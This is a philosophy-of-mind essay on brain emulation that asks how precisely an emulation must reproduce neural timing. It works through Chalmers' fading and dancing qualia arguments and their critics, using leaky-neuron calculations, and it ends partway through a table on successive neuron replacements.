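# Neural timing and the question of how exact a brain emulation must be

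## Functionalism, neuron replacement and the timescales of the brain

A brain emulation is a model of one particular brain that runs on other hardware and does what that brain does. Nobody has yet built one of a human brain. The idea interests neuroscientists because a working emulation would test their models of the brain, and philosophers because the copy might have experiences, so that there would be something it is like for it to see a colour or feel pain. Many who think it would have experiences hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised, whatever the system is made of, so an emulation with the same organisation would have the same mind. But a copy on different hardware is unlikely to match the timing of the original brain's activity exactly. How close must the timing be for the organisation to count as the same, and would a difference of a millisecond matter to experience?

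### Functionalism and the machine table

Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on functional organisation, the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates it with a deliberately crude account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a desire to be out of that state, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some kind of neural activity plays that role. On this account, a silicon device with a state that played the same role would also be in pain.

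The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for functionalism in *The nature of mental states* (1975). Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, and he pointed out that it would be surprising if bodies so different shared one physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain and in no creature that cannot feel it. His argument rests on multiple realizability, the premise that many physically different states can realise, or amount to, the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the use of this premise in the philosophy of mind to Putnam.

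Putnam borrowed the machine table from the theory of computation to describe what such different creatures have in common. A machine table is a list of rules. In the simplest kind, every rule has the form "if the machine is in state S<sub>i</sub> and receives input I<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state S<sub>k</sub> and produces output O<sub>l</sub>". Putnam's version gives probabilities for the next state and the outputs. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, gives a small example, a machine that registers whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. It starts in state S1.

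| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input "1" | Output "Odd", go to S2 | Output "Even", go to S1 |

S1 is defined entirely by its place in this table. A machine of gears and pulleys could be in S1, and so could an electronic circuit. In a longer piece also titled *What Is Functionalism?*, Block (2007) says that any system realizes the table if its inputs, outputs and states stand in the relations the table lists. Those relations must also hold for inputs that never arrive. Someone could shout "one" twice at a bucket of water and label its condition at the first shout S1 and at the second S2. That would not make the water a counting machine, because nothing in it guarantees the right result for a different series of inputs.

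The machine table specifies which state follows which, but not how long each state lasts or how long each transition takes. Gears that take a minute per step and a chip that takes a billionth of a second realise the same table equally well. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, remarks that classical discussions of functionalism tended to ignore time because all that mattered was whether the machine got the job done.

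A functionalist can include time in a machine table, for example by letting each step last exactly a millisecond and dividing slow processes into many intermediate states. But somebody has to choose the length of the step, and a table with microsecond steps will distinguish systems that a table with millisecond steps treats as alike. Putnam's definitions allow such choices because one physical system can realise many machine tables at once. It therefore has a functional organisation only relative to a description. The grain of a description is how finely it distinguishes parts, states and times.

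Block discusses a similar difficulty with two people who stub their toes, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". If that difference matters to how states are classified, their pains have different effects and so count as different states. The same is true of the desires and beliefs connected with the pains, so the two people share almost no mental states. Block concludes that functionalists need a coarser way of telling states apart. The same difficulty arises for two people whose cries differ by a millisecond, and differences in timing can be arbitrarily small.

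### Brain emulation and neuron replacement

The standard account of emulation is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The plan is to scan a brain in detail and use the scan to build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In their terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, whereas an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some suitable level of description.

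Their more exact version treats the brain as a state x that changes step by step according to a rule f, under inputs I, and produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

The copy has a state X and a rule F. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as "the same" for the purpose at hand. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, once the copy's states are matched to the brain's. The tolerance applies to states and outputs at a given step, not to the time the computer spends on it. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original "possibly with a speed difference".

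A recent experiment shows why the definition should include internal causes. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, even though its wiring diagram came from a worm. The matching behaviour was therefore no evidence that the model worked as a fly does.

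How much detail an emulation needs is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom assume what they call scale separation, meaning that at some level between single atoms and whole brain regions, the slower and larger processes stop being sensitive to the details of the faster and smaller ones. In a computer, for example, one can follow the logical operations without tracking the electric currents beneath them. The assumption implies that timing differences shorter than some duration don't affect the slower processes. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind their report expected the right level to lie somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside each cell.

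Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction between simulation and emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and expressly leave consciousness aside. According to their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), an emulation must at least include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, distinguish types of cell, and operate at the timescale on which neurons fire. No existing model of a mammal's brain comes close to meeting these requirements. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a simulation of the human brain a few decades away. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that even the much-publicised virtual flies of 2026 are not uploaded animals.

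Philosophers usually approach the question of experience by imagining that surgeons replace the neurons in a living brain one by one, each with an artificial unit that responds to its inputs just as the old cell did. The brain keeps its organisation throughout, and the person goes on talking and acting as before. The argument concludes that experience survives, because it would be odd for it to fade while organisation and behaviour stayed the same.

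Godfrey-Smith credits the idea to Zenon Pylyshyn, who may have been the first to propose it, and to David Chalmers, who developed it in detail to argue that systems with the same causal organisation have the same experience. Godfrey-Smith rejects the phrase "just as the old cell did", arguing that functional similarity comes in degrees.

### How neurons signal

Most neurons signal by spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. In Mineault's description, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the voltage across its outer membrane reaches a threshold. The spike travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to a synapse, the junction with another neuron. At a chemical synapse, it triggers the release of a substance that slightly changes the voltage of the receiving cell. This change is called a postsynaptic potential, and if enough of them add up, the receiving cell fires in turn.

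The conduction delay is the time a spike takes to travel along the axon, which equals the axon's length divided by the spike's speed. At one metre per second, a spike takes ten milliseconds to cover a centimetre, and at ten metres per second it takes one millisecond. The synapse adds a further delay, commonly on the order of a millisecond.

In the receiving cell, the membrane time constant determines how long an input goes on counting. Charge leaks out through the membrane, so the effect of an input dies away. In the simplest model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, an input that raises the voltage by an amount a has an effect of a·e<sup>−t/τ</sup> after a time t, where τ is the time constant, the product of the membrane's resistance and its capacitance. Two equal inputs that arrive a time d apart therefore reach a peak of

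a(1 + e<sup>−d/τ</sup>).

Suppose that two inputs each raise a neuron's voltage by an amount a, and that each rise decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The voltage peaks at 2a if the inputs arrive together, at about 1.90a if they arrive one millisecond apart, and at about 1.37a if they arrive ten milliseconds apart. So whether the neuron fires can depend on how close together its inputs arrive.

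Other signals are slower and less precisely targeted. Neurons release some substances into the surrounding fluid, where they spread gradually and change how other cells respond, sometimes for seconds or minutes. Some neurons also exchange molecules directly through channels called gap junctions. Block, in passages that Godfrey-Smith quotes, says both mechanisms might be hard to reproduce at the proper speed in an artificial replacement.

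Large groups of neurons also show oscillations, rhythmic rises and falls in electrical activity. Electrodes on the scalp pick these up as brain waves. According to Godfrey-Smith, they depend largely on ion movements across membranes that are too weak to set off a spike, so they are partly distinct from spiking. Researchers name them by frequency. The beta rhythm that Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan recorded in fruit flies runs at 20 to 30 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts 33 to 50 milliseconds.

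The processes that an emulator might have to reproduce, learning included, cover an enormous range of durations.

| Process | Typical duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fast processes inside a cell | Microseconds or less | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| A spike, as fine electrodes locate it in time | Milliseconds | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| One cycle of a beta rhythm | 33–50 milliseconds | Godfrey-Smith (from the frequency) |
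| Activity slow relative to spiking | Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds or more | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Short-term learning | Seconds | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Medium-term learning | Days | Zanichelli and colleagues |

Recording methods cover this range much less evenly. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only in hundreds or a few thousand cells at once. Calcium imaging, which uses fluorescent dyes or proteins to follow far larger populations, often takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that it misses individual spikes in many types of neuron. Wiring diagrams give the number of synapses between two cells but, as Mineault points out, leave out the delay at each synapse, so they do not supply the missing timing.

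### Four meanings of "timing"

Suppose neuron A fires when a light flashes, B and C both fire 5 milliseconds later, and D fires 12 milliseconds after the flash. A copy could match or miss this pattern in four respects.

*Duration* is how long a process takes, here 12 milliseconds from A to D. Some neural circuits register durations themselves. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano, interviewed in *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025), trained slices of living brain tissue with pulses of light, and the neurons came to predict when the next pulse was due. Buonomano considers timing a general property of neural circuits rather than a specialised function.

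*Order* is the sequence in which events occur, such as A, then B and C, then D. It is the only one of the four that a machine table captures. Buonomano prefers the word "ordinality", since order needs no clock. His example is the transformer, the design behind current language models, which receives all the words of a sentence at once, each labelled with its position. It can tell "I am" from "am I" without measuring the time between the words.

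*Simultaneity* is whether parallel events happen at the same time, as B and C do. No measurement establishes perfect coincidence, so a claim of synchrony needs a stated time window. If C fires a millisecond after B, the two are synchronous within a window of 5 milliseconds but not within one of half a millisecond.

*Overall speed* is how fast the whole system runs. If everything takes twice as long, B and C fire at 10 milliseconds and D at 24, but the order and proportions stay the same, and B and C still fire together. Godfrey-Smith compares this to a word processor that runs on two computers, but faster on one. Sandberg and Bostrom's "speed difference" is a change of this kind. It is harmless within the model, though a slowed copy with a body in the ordinary world would fall behind events around it.

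### A neuron that answers one millisecond late

Suppose surgeons replace one neuron with a unit that fires in response to exactly the same inputs, except that each spike leaves one millisecond later than the old cell's would have. This is a systematic delay, a shift that is always in the same direction, unlike jitter, which is random variation around an unchanged average.

A machine table with coarse steps will show no change. In a finer description, the effect depends on the neighbouring cells. Suppose the late spike used to reach a receiving cell at the same time as a spike from elsewhere. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the combined peak drops from 2a to 1.90a, about 5 per cent. If the receiving cell's threshold is 1.8a, it still fires. If the threshold is 1.95a, the small delay stops it from firing.

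The delay may also affect learning. In an interview with the AI research institute MIRI, *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene describes synaptic strength as based on differences between the firing times of the sending and receiving cells. Usually, a synapse grows stronger when the sender fires just before the receiver and weaker when it fires just after. If two cells used to fire half a millisecond apart, an extra millisecond of delay can reverse their order. Koene still thinks that a model at the level of spike timing may often be good enough, and may capture everything we can perceive.

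If the surgeons replace every neuron with a unit of the same sort, the brain slows unevenly, because each unit adds a millisecond while the axons conduct as fast as before. A signal that passes through three cells arrives three milliseconds late and one that passes through eight arrives eight milliseconds late, so two signals that used to arrive together now arrive five milliseconds apart. A loop of ten cells that took 40 milliseconds now takes 50, and a rhythm that depended on it falls from 25 cycles a second to 20.

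If one neuron fires late, whether the brain is still the same for all practical purposes depends on a tolerance, which people choose to suit their purposes. But whether the patient's experience has changed does not seem to be up to anyone's choice. Is there a fact about how late the neuron can fire before the brain stops having the same organisation, and does the patient's experience depend on that fact?

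## The view that the same causal organisation gives the same experience

The philosopher David Chalmers holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). On this view, a system of silicon chips with the brain's organisation would have the same experiences as the brain, and so would a large population of people passing signals to one another, if it had that organisation too.

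He means this as a claim about the laws of nature. He accepts that one can consistently imagine a silicon copy that has no experience, just as one can imagine a world where relativity doesn't hold. He also leaves open whether experience is physical.

### What has to be the same

Chalmers specifies a functional organisation by listing a number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules that govern them. The rules state how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' states. The specification leaves out what the components are made of. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share a functional organisation and are in corresponding states at the time in question. Without the second condition, a person's sleeping twin might count as a duplicate.

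A brain has many causal organisations, depending on how finely one divides it. At a coarse level, it is two interacting hemispheres. Chalmers needs a principled way to choose a level, and he accepts any that is fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. For the human brain, he expects the level of single neurons to be fine enough, and he thinks a coarser level might also be.

Groups of neurons might form larger units whose interactions are enough to fix everything the patient is disposed to say and do. If the neuron's one-millisecond delay does not affect those interactions, the organisation is the same at a fine enough grain, and the principle implies that the patient's experience is the same too. If the delay changes the organisation at every such grain, the principle implies neither that the experience changes nor that it stays the same. It gives only a sufficient condition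 for having the same experience, so two differently organised brains may still have the same experiences.

Block's problem of "damn" and "darn" arises for this standard too. Strictly speaking, a patient who says "red" a millisecond later than before has a different disposition, and the definition sets no margin within which such a difference can be ignored.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers argues for his principle by assuming that it is false and deriving something hard to believe. Suppose Dave has a silicon isomorph, Robot, with no qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as what it is like to see red. Dave is at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms in view, a noisy crowd around him and a throbbing headache. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip that has the same local function. Tiny converters translate between the chip's digital signals and the signals of neighbouring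 cells. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips directly, with no chemistry in between. They continue until no neurons remain and Dave's brain is a copy of Robot's.

Experience is present at the start of this series and absent at the end. If it vanished at a single step, the surgeons could turn a whole field of vivid experience off and on by swapping one neuron for its chip and back again. They could divide that step further, until replacing a few molecules was enough. Chalmers finds this very unlikely, because in every known fundamental law one quantity depends continuously on another.

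The alternative is that experience fades. Joe, a person somewhere in the middle of the series, would then experience tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, a distant rumble where Dave hears a roar, and only a mild twinge of headache. But Joe has Dave's organisation, so he would still exclaim about the vivid uniforms, complain about the noise and tell apart just as many shades of red. If making a judgement is a matter of functional organisation, he would also judge that the colours are vivid. He would be conscious and rational, but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. This differs from ordinary fading, such as falling asleep, in which people also lose the ability to discriminate and report. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience has probably not faded, and that Robot is therefore conscious too.

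In the philosopher John Searle's version of the middle of the series, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could amount to this new belief. The remaining neurons do what they always did, and the chips do what the old neurons did, so the patient's horror would have to be independent of all the processing in his head.

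### Dancing qualia

The fading argument does not rule out a silicon brain whose owner sees blue where the original person saw red. The owner's experiences could be as vivid and finely distinguished as the original person's, so the owner would not be mistaken in the way Joe is. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility.

Suppose that two isomorphs differ in experience, one seeing red and the other blue. Between them is a series of intermediate brains, with 10 per cent replaced by silicon, then 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The brains on either side of that step, A and B, differ in one circuit, at most a tenth of the whole, which is neural in A and silicon in B. Surgeons now install a copy of B's silicon circuit in A's head as a backup, with a switch between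 the two circuits. Both circuits receive the same signals, so their states stay matched, but only one at a time acts on the rest of the brain.

When someone flips the switch, A becomes in effect the same system as B, and A's experience of the apple changes from red to blue. If the person keeps flipping it, the experience alternates between the two colours. A notices nothing, because every disposition to judge, exclaim or hesitate is exactly what it would have been without the switching. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that an attentive, rational person's experience could change so much without the person being able to notice. If it could, he adds, our own qualia might be changing like this all the time, since the molecules in our neurons change constantly while the neurons' function stays the same.

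The argument has some loopholes, which he considers unattractive. A change of colour might be too slight to notice, or might occur only at the unattended edge of vision. The argument also does not strictly rule out an effect of speed on experience, because an isomorph that ran much faster or slower than the original would need adjusting before the two could exchange circuits.

If the silicon circuit responded a millisecond late and this altered processing in the rest of the brain, the two circuits would not share a causal organisation, and the argument would not apply to them. If the delay altered nothing that A could notice or do, the same reasoning would count against any large change in A's experience.

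Chalmers makes a similar point about silicon in general. If no chip can do what a neuron does, because there is too little room for it or because no computation can reproduce what neurons do, then there are no silicon isomorphs, and the principle about isomorphs is unaffected. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle is even consistent with the hypothesis that every possible isomorph of a conscious brain consists of neurons, glia and similar cells. One can therefore conclude little from the principle about an actual emulation without first showing that the emulation is an isomorph.

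### Objections to the replacement arguments

Both arguments depend on the premise that rational, attentive people can notice large changes in their own experience. Chalmers says that Joe has no malfunction, since he functions exactly as Dave does. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block objects that this begs the question. Joe's introspection is wrong about almost everything, which on a natural reading is a malfunction. Denying this requires assuming that functional organisation alone determines what counts as a malfunction. Mogensen thinks the objection is fair and that the premise needs better support. He still finds something bizarre about Joe's case, and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

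Some real patients are as badly mistaken as Joe. In Anton syndrome, people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because the patients' reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired, but this reply relies on the notion of impairment that Block disputes.

Carrying out the operation and asking the patient would not help. Chalmers predicts that, with the backup circuit in his head, he would report a constant shade of red. He grants that this would not be proof, but thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. An isomorph, however, would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed, because the surgeons have preserved everything that produces reports. The philosophers David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel raised a similar difficulty in 2021 for a test proposed by Susan Schneider, in which people with chips in place of some of their neurons introspect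 and say whether anything is missing. Anyone who already doubted that chips can support consciousness has the same grounds for doubting what these people say. The fading and dancing arguments do not need the report as evidence, but they do need the premise that experience and judgement cannot differ so greatly.

Other critics defend the possibility that experience vanishes suddenly. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) imagined that the vividness of experience, H, obeys the equation

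dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L reflects the number of active neurons. Apart from H = 0, the stable level of vividness is given by H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2, which requires L to be above −1/4. Just above that value, H is still about 0.71. Just below it, the only steady level is zero, so the loss of a single neuron could make a fairly vivid experience collapse. Mogensen answers that there is no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He also points out that H passes through all the values in between on its way down, so the equation does not describe a true jump.

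Mogensen avoids the choice between fading and sudden loss in a different way. If an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and only a biological brain will do, then replacing neurons preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the thing displaying it is still a brain. He compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Likewise, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but he definitely has no other experience, including a muted one. So no single replacement takes the patient from definitely having the experience to definitely lacking it, and nobody who is definitely conscious is badly wrong about what their experience is like.

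Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, one neuron does make the difference, and Mogensen argues that this is less strange than it sounds. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until no sentence is left.

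Mogensen's objection works only if experience depends on the brain as a whole. Otherwise, if surgeons first replaced all the neurons that carry visual information, the patient might lose only visual experience and fail to notice, which would revive the fading argument. Mogensen rules this out by assuming that parts of a brain-wide pattern are conscious only as parts of the whole. Chalmers accepts a similar holism about experience, with some caveats. One of the main reasons to reject holism is the theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people may be unable to introspect such activity, in which case Chalmers's premise about noticing is in doubt anyway.

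Mogensen also assumes that borderline cases of consciousness are possible, which Chalmers and many others think they are not. He cites evolution, which led from single cells to human beings so gradually that a sharp first moment of consciousness seems incredible. If both his assumptions hold, the fading argument cannot refute someone who already thinks that consciousness requires a biological brain, though the assumptions give no independent reason to think so.

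Gao (2026), in *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism*, runs the replacement in the opposite direction, from a silicon system to biological neurons. Many people consider gradual replacement the most promising way to upload a mind while preserving consciousness and personal identity. Gao argues that preserving the functional organisation does not guarantee this result. A defender of Chalmers can reply that the fading argument compares a series of systems and does not depend on the order in which surgeons produce them. The reversed series still ends in an ordinary conscious brain, and experience must still appear either all at once or dimly, in people who are wrong about their own experience. The direction could, however, matter to the separate question of whether the same person survives the whole process.

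### The combinatorial-state automaton

All these arguments rely on the idea of the same organisation, but none includes a formal test for it. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) provides one, using combinatorial-state automata. Putnam's machine table treats the whole system as being in a single state at a time, whereas a combinatorial-state automaton has a vector of substates, [S¹, S², S³, …], one for each component. Each component has a rule that determines its next substate from the whole of the old vector and the inputs.

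In a simple example, three neurons, A, B and C, are each either firing (1) or silent (0), and C fires just after A and B have fired together. A vector lists their states in that order. The rule for C turns [1, 1, 0] into a vector that ends in 1, and any vector with a 0 for A or B into one that ends in 0.

A physical system implements the automaton if one can match its parts and their states to the substates so that the system reliably makes every transition in the rules. As with Block's counting machine, this includes transitions that never come up. The parts should normally be distinct regions of the system. An automaton with 1,000 components and ten substates for each has 10<sup>1000</sup> possible vectors, so a system has to meet at least that many conditions. Chalmers uses this to answer Searle's suggestion that a wall could count as running a word processor. He grants that a single object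 implements many automata and that people's interests determine which ones they care about, but he holds that whether it implements a given one is an objective matter.

The automaton captures what Chalmers calls causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts. Some properties survive every change that preserves this pattern, but flying does not, since an aeroplane on the ground has the same causal topology as it had in the air. Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad have objected that a computer model of a mind is no more a mind than a model of a hurricane is a hurricane. Harnad returned to the dispute in *The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012), a commentary on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers answers that a hurricane needs wind, whereas a mind needs only the right causal topology.

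He says that stretching or expanding a system preserves its causal topology. For a brain, this can be true only within limits. If every axon became twice as long and conducted at the same speed, all the conduction delays would double, while the synaptic delays and membrane time constants stayed the same. Two signals that used to reach a cell together by different routes might then arrive at different times, and the cell might no longer fire. That would change the pattern of interaction and therefore, by the definition, the causal topology.

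### Two spikes, three milliseconds apart

Anyone who applies the automaton to a brain has to choose how long a step lasts, as with Putnam's machine table. Substates at the same step count as simultaneous, and "previous" means one step earlier.

Suppose a unit fires only if both of its inputs arrive in the same time step, and the spikes arrive at 11 and 14 milliseconds.

| Length of step | Step containing the first spike | Step containing the second spike | Does the unit fire? |
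|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms, counted from 0 | 10–15 ms | 10–15 ms | Yes |
| 1 ms, counted from 0 | 11–12 ms | 14–15 ms | No |
| 5 ms, counted from 2 | 7–12 ms | 12–17 ms | No |

The spikes are the same in each row, but the choice of time steps determines whether they count as simultaneous. Shifting the 5-millisecond steps by 2 milliseconds is enough to reverse the result.

The requirement that a real system follow the rules limits this freedom. Suppose the leaky neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds has a threshold of 1.8a, where a is the effect of one input. Two inputs d milliseconds apart make it fire if 1 + e<sup>−d/10</sup> is at least 1.8, so they must arrive within about 2.2 milliseconds of each other. Spikes at 11 and 14 milliseconds bring it only to 1.74a, so it stays silent. The neuron therefore does not implement the rule with 5-millisecond steps counted from 0, under which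 it should have fired. It also does not implement the rule with 1-millisecond steps, because spikes at 11.5 and 12.5 milliseconds make it fire even though they fall into different steps.

A better automaton would have additional substates to record how many steps ago the last input came, but it would still make mistakes. If steps have length h, two inputs that fall k steps apart can be separated by anything between (k − 1)h and (k + 1)h. With steps of 1 millisecond, inputs two steps apart may be separated by 1.1 milliseconds, which makes the neuron fire, or by 2.9, which does not. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds narrow the range for each k to 0.2 milliseconds, but no finite step eliminates it.

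### Whether organisation includes timing

Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, accepts much of Chalmers's account but objects that it leaves out timing, which psychologists need to find out what a brain is computing. A serial process and a parallel one can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and reaction times are among the main evidence for telling them apart. The classic experiments on mental rotation measured how long people took to compare pictures of objects at different angles, and a model that specifies only the sequence of steps cannot predict those times.

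Miłkowski also imagines a machine that reads "T" or "F" on a paper tape and prints the opposite. Its reading head is so worn that it tears the paper. The automaton's rules include nothing about wear, so they cannot be used to predict the failure, although a blueprint of the machine could be. Miłkowski concludes that an account of implementation should describe the whole causal mechanism, including its speed and the ways it can break down. He thinks replacing Chalmers's automaton with a more flexible abstract formalism would not be enough, because such formalisms also leave out the hardware's processing speed.

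Reaction times are a problem for Chalmers by his own standard. He requires an organisation fine enough to determine how people are disposed to behave, which includes how quickly they answer. An automaton whose steps have no fixed length does not determine this speed. The automaton is therefore incomplete as it stands, but this does not show that experience depends on timing in a way that organisation cannot capture.

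In *The Place of Time in Cognition*, Weiskopf defends models without durations against Tim van Gelder and Robert Port, who argue that cognition unfolds in real time and that models built from discrete steps are therefore inadequate. He agrees that time in a Turing machine is only the order of its states, so it makes no sense to ask how long the machine spent in state 209, or what state it was in between times 54 and 55. But he denies that every physical change in a person is a change of cognitive state. A person may stay in the same cognitive state while transmitter molecules drift a little further across a synapse and a muscle fibre contracts imperceptibly.

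Modellers who want to predict durations can add an assumption about how long each basic operation takes. Weiskopf points out that van Gelder and Port's allies do this too. Decision field theory, a model of choice that van Gelder praises, has a parameter for the time taken to consider one pair of possible consequences, which its creators set by fitting the data. Weiskopf also sees a problem with making timing essential. If the fine details of its timing defined a mental process, hardly any two people would share one, and psychologists would have to write separate equations for each individual.

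This is a good reason for psychologists to ignore small timing differences when generalising about many people, but whether two people's experiences are the same does not depend on which generalisations psychologists find useful.

Chalmers's original paper, whose critics he answered in *The Varieties of Computation*, already contained a way to add time. He proposed letting the substates take any real value, then replacing the stepwise rules with differential equations, which describe how each quantity changes from moment to moment. In his view, whether the result still counts as computation is largely a matter of terminology. He expects the extension will rarely be necessary, because a discrete model can be as accurate as one likes and the remaining error would be negligible compared with the noise in the brain.

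Miłkowski doubts that the extension would work. He knows of no universal model of continuous computation like the Turing machine for discrete computation, and he thinks the equations would only describe the system again without showing how it is built. The lack of a universal model matters to Chalmers's further claim that running the right program is enough for having a mind, but it matters less to organisational invariance, which Chalmers defends even assuming that no computation can reproduce what neurons do.

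For the leaky neuron, the continuous description is short. Each incoming spike raises the voltage V by a, and between spikes

dV/dt = −V/τ.

Nobody now has to choose a time step. With spikes at 11 and 14 milliseconds and a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds, the voltage peaks at 1.74a, and the threshold determines whether the cell fires. But τ is now part of the organisation. Suppose the surgeons' replacement has a time constant of 10.1 milliseconds and the same threshold of 1.8a. The old cell fired for spikes up to 2.23 milliseconds apart, and the new one fires for spikes up to 2.25 milliseconds apart. Strictly, the two cells have different organisations, although they respond differently only to pairs of spikes between 2.23 and 2.25 milliseconds apart.

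## The view that functional similarity comes in degrees

Godfrey-Smith would say that the cells with time constants of 10 and 10.1 milliseconds are functionally very similar, and that there is no further question about whether they have the same function. In his 2023 talk, he says philosophers have got used to assuming that a brain could have a perfect functional duplicate, a system in different hardware that does exactly what the brain does. He doesn't think this idea really makes sense, and he credits the philosopher Rosa Cao with changing his mind about how much hardware matters.

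In his book *Reality+*, Chalmers asks readers to suppose that a computer perfectly simulates every neuron, every glial cell (the brain's other main type of cell) and any other physical process that affects how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith (2023) criticised this kind of premise in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, a commentary on the book. Chalmers replied that simulated people only have to be humanlike, so worries about perfect simulation no longer apply. Godfrey-Smith (2025) answers in *Simulation Scenarios* that Chalmers also uses perfect simulations to argue that a mind's material doesn't matter, and that this argument still depends on them.

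### Why the question has no answer

The argument has five steps.

1. Some facts about timing matter to what a brain does, such as how long a whole process takes and whether parallel processes coincide.
2. Other details of timing probably matter very little. They are still part of what the brain does, so a brain in which they change is doing something slightly different.
3. One can describe what a brain does coarsely or finely, and no grain is the correct one for deciding whether two brains do the same thing.
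4. Two systems are therefore functionally similar to some degree. Whether they count as "the same" depends on the grain and on how much difference one allows.
5. The question "how exact must the timing of a perfect duplicate be?" specifies neither, so it has no answer.

Godfrey-Smith calls the question of how exact an emulation must be "ill-posed". Adding a purpose and a tolerance makes it answerable. For example, an experiment could measure how many milliseconds of timing error a copy can have and still catch a ball nine times out of ten. Even a single brain repeats itself only to a degree, and whether a few extra ions or an arm raised a millimetre higher than last time matters also depends on the purpose and tolerance.

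Step 3 is the most open to challenge. In a digital computer, one grain has a special status. A logic gate treats every voltage above a threshold as a 1, and a signal that arrives slightly late within a clock cycle has the same effect as one that arrives early. These differences disappear at the next operation, so two chips can run exactly the same program despite small physical differences.

If neurons also erased small differences, the way the brain works would give it a special grain. The leaky neuron with a threshold of 1.8a erases them only partly. It fires whether its two inputs arrive one or two milliseconds apart, but it fires when the second input arrives, so it passes a delay in that input on to the next cell. Whether the brain has a special grain is therefore partly an empirical question. It would have one if the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom assume exists.

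### An extra millisecond of experience

Godfrey-Smith extends the point to experience. He says that if a process that underlies experience lasts a millisecond longer in the copy, the experience also differs, though only by a tiny amount.

This is easiest to accept for duration. If a pain lasts exactly as long as the process underlying it, then when the process lasts a millisecond longer, so does the pain. It doesn't follow that the pain feels different or that the patient could notice the extra millisecond. The argument also doesn't apply to a process that starts a millisecond late but runs for its usual time.

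Concluding that the pain would feel different requires the further premise that every change in the underlying process changes the quality of the experience. Some properties do not depend on every physical detail. A gas, for example, can stay at the same temperature while its molecules change places. If an experience depended on a cell's average firing rate over 50 milliseconds, moving one spike by a millisecond within that period would not affect it.

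### Twenty replacements

Suppose surgeons replace twenty neurons that lie one after another on the path from a signal to a patient's response. Each replacement delays the response by 0.2 milliseconds. The surgeons count two brains as the same if their response times differ by no more than 1 millisecond.

| Neurons replaced | Total delay | Within 1 ms of the brain one step earlier? | Within 1 ms of the original brain? |
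|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 ms | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 1.0 ms | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 1.2 ms | Yes | No |
| 10 | 2.0 ms | Yes | No |
| 20 | 4.0 ms | Yes | No |

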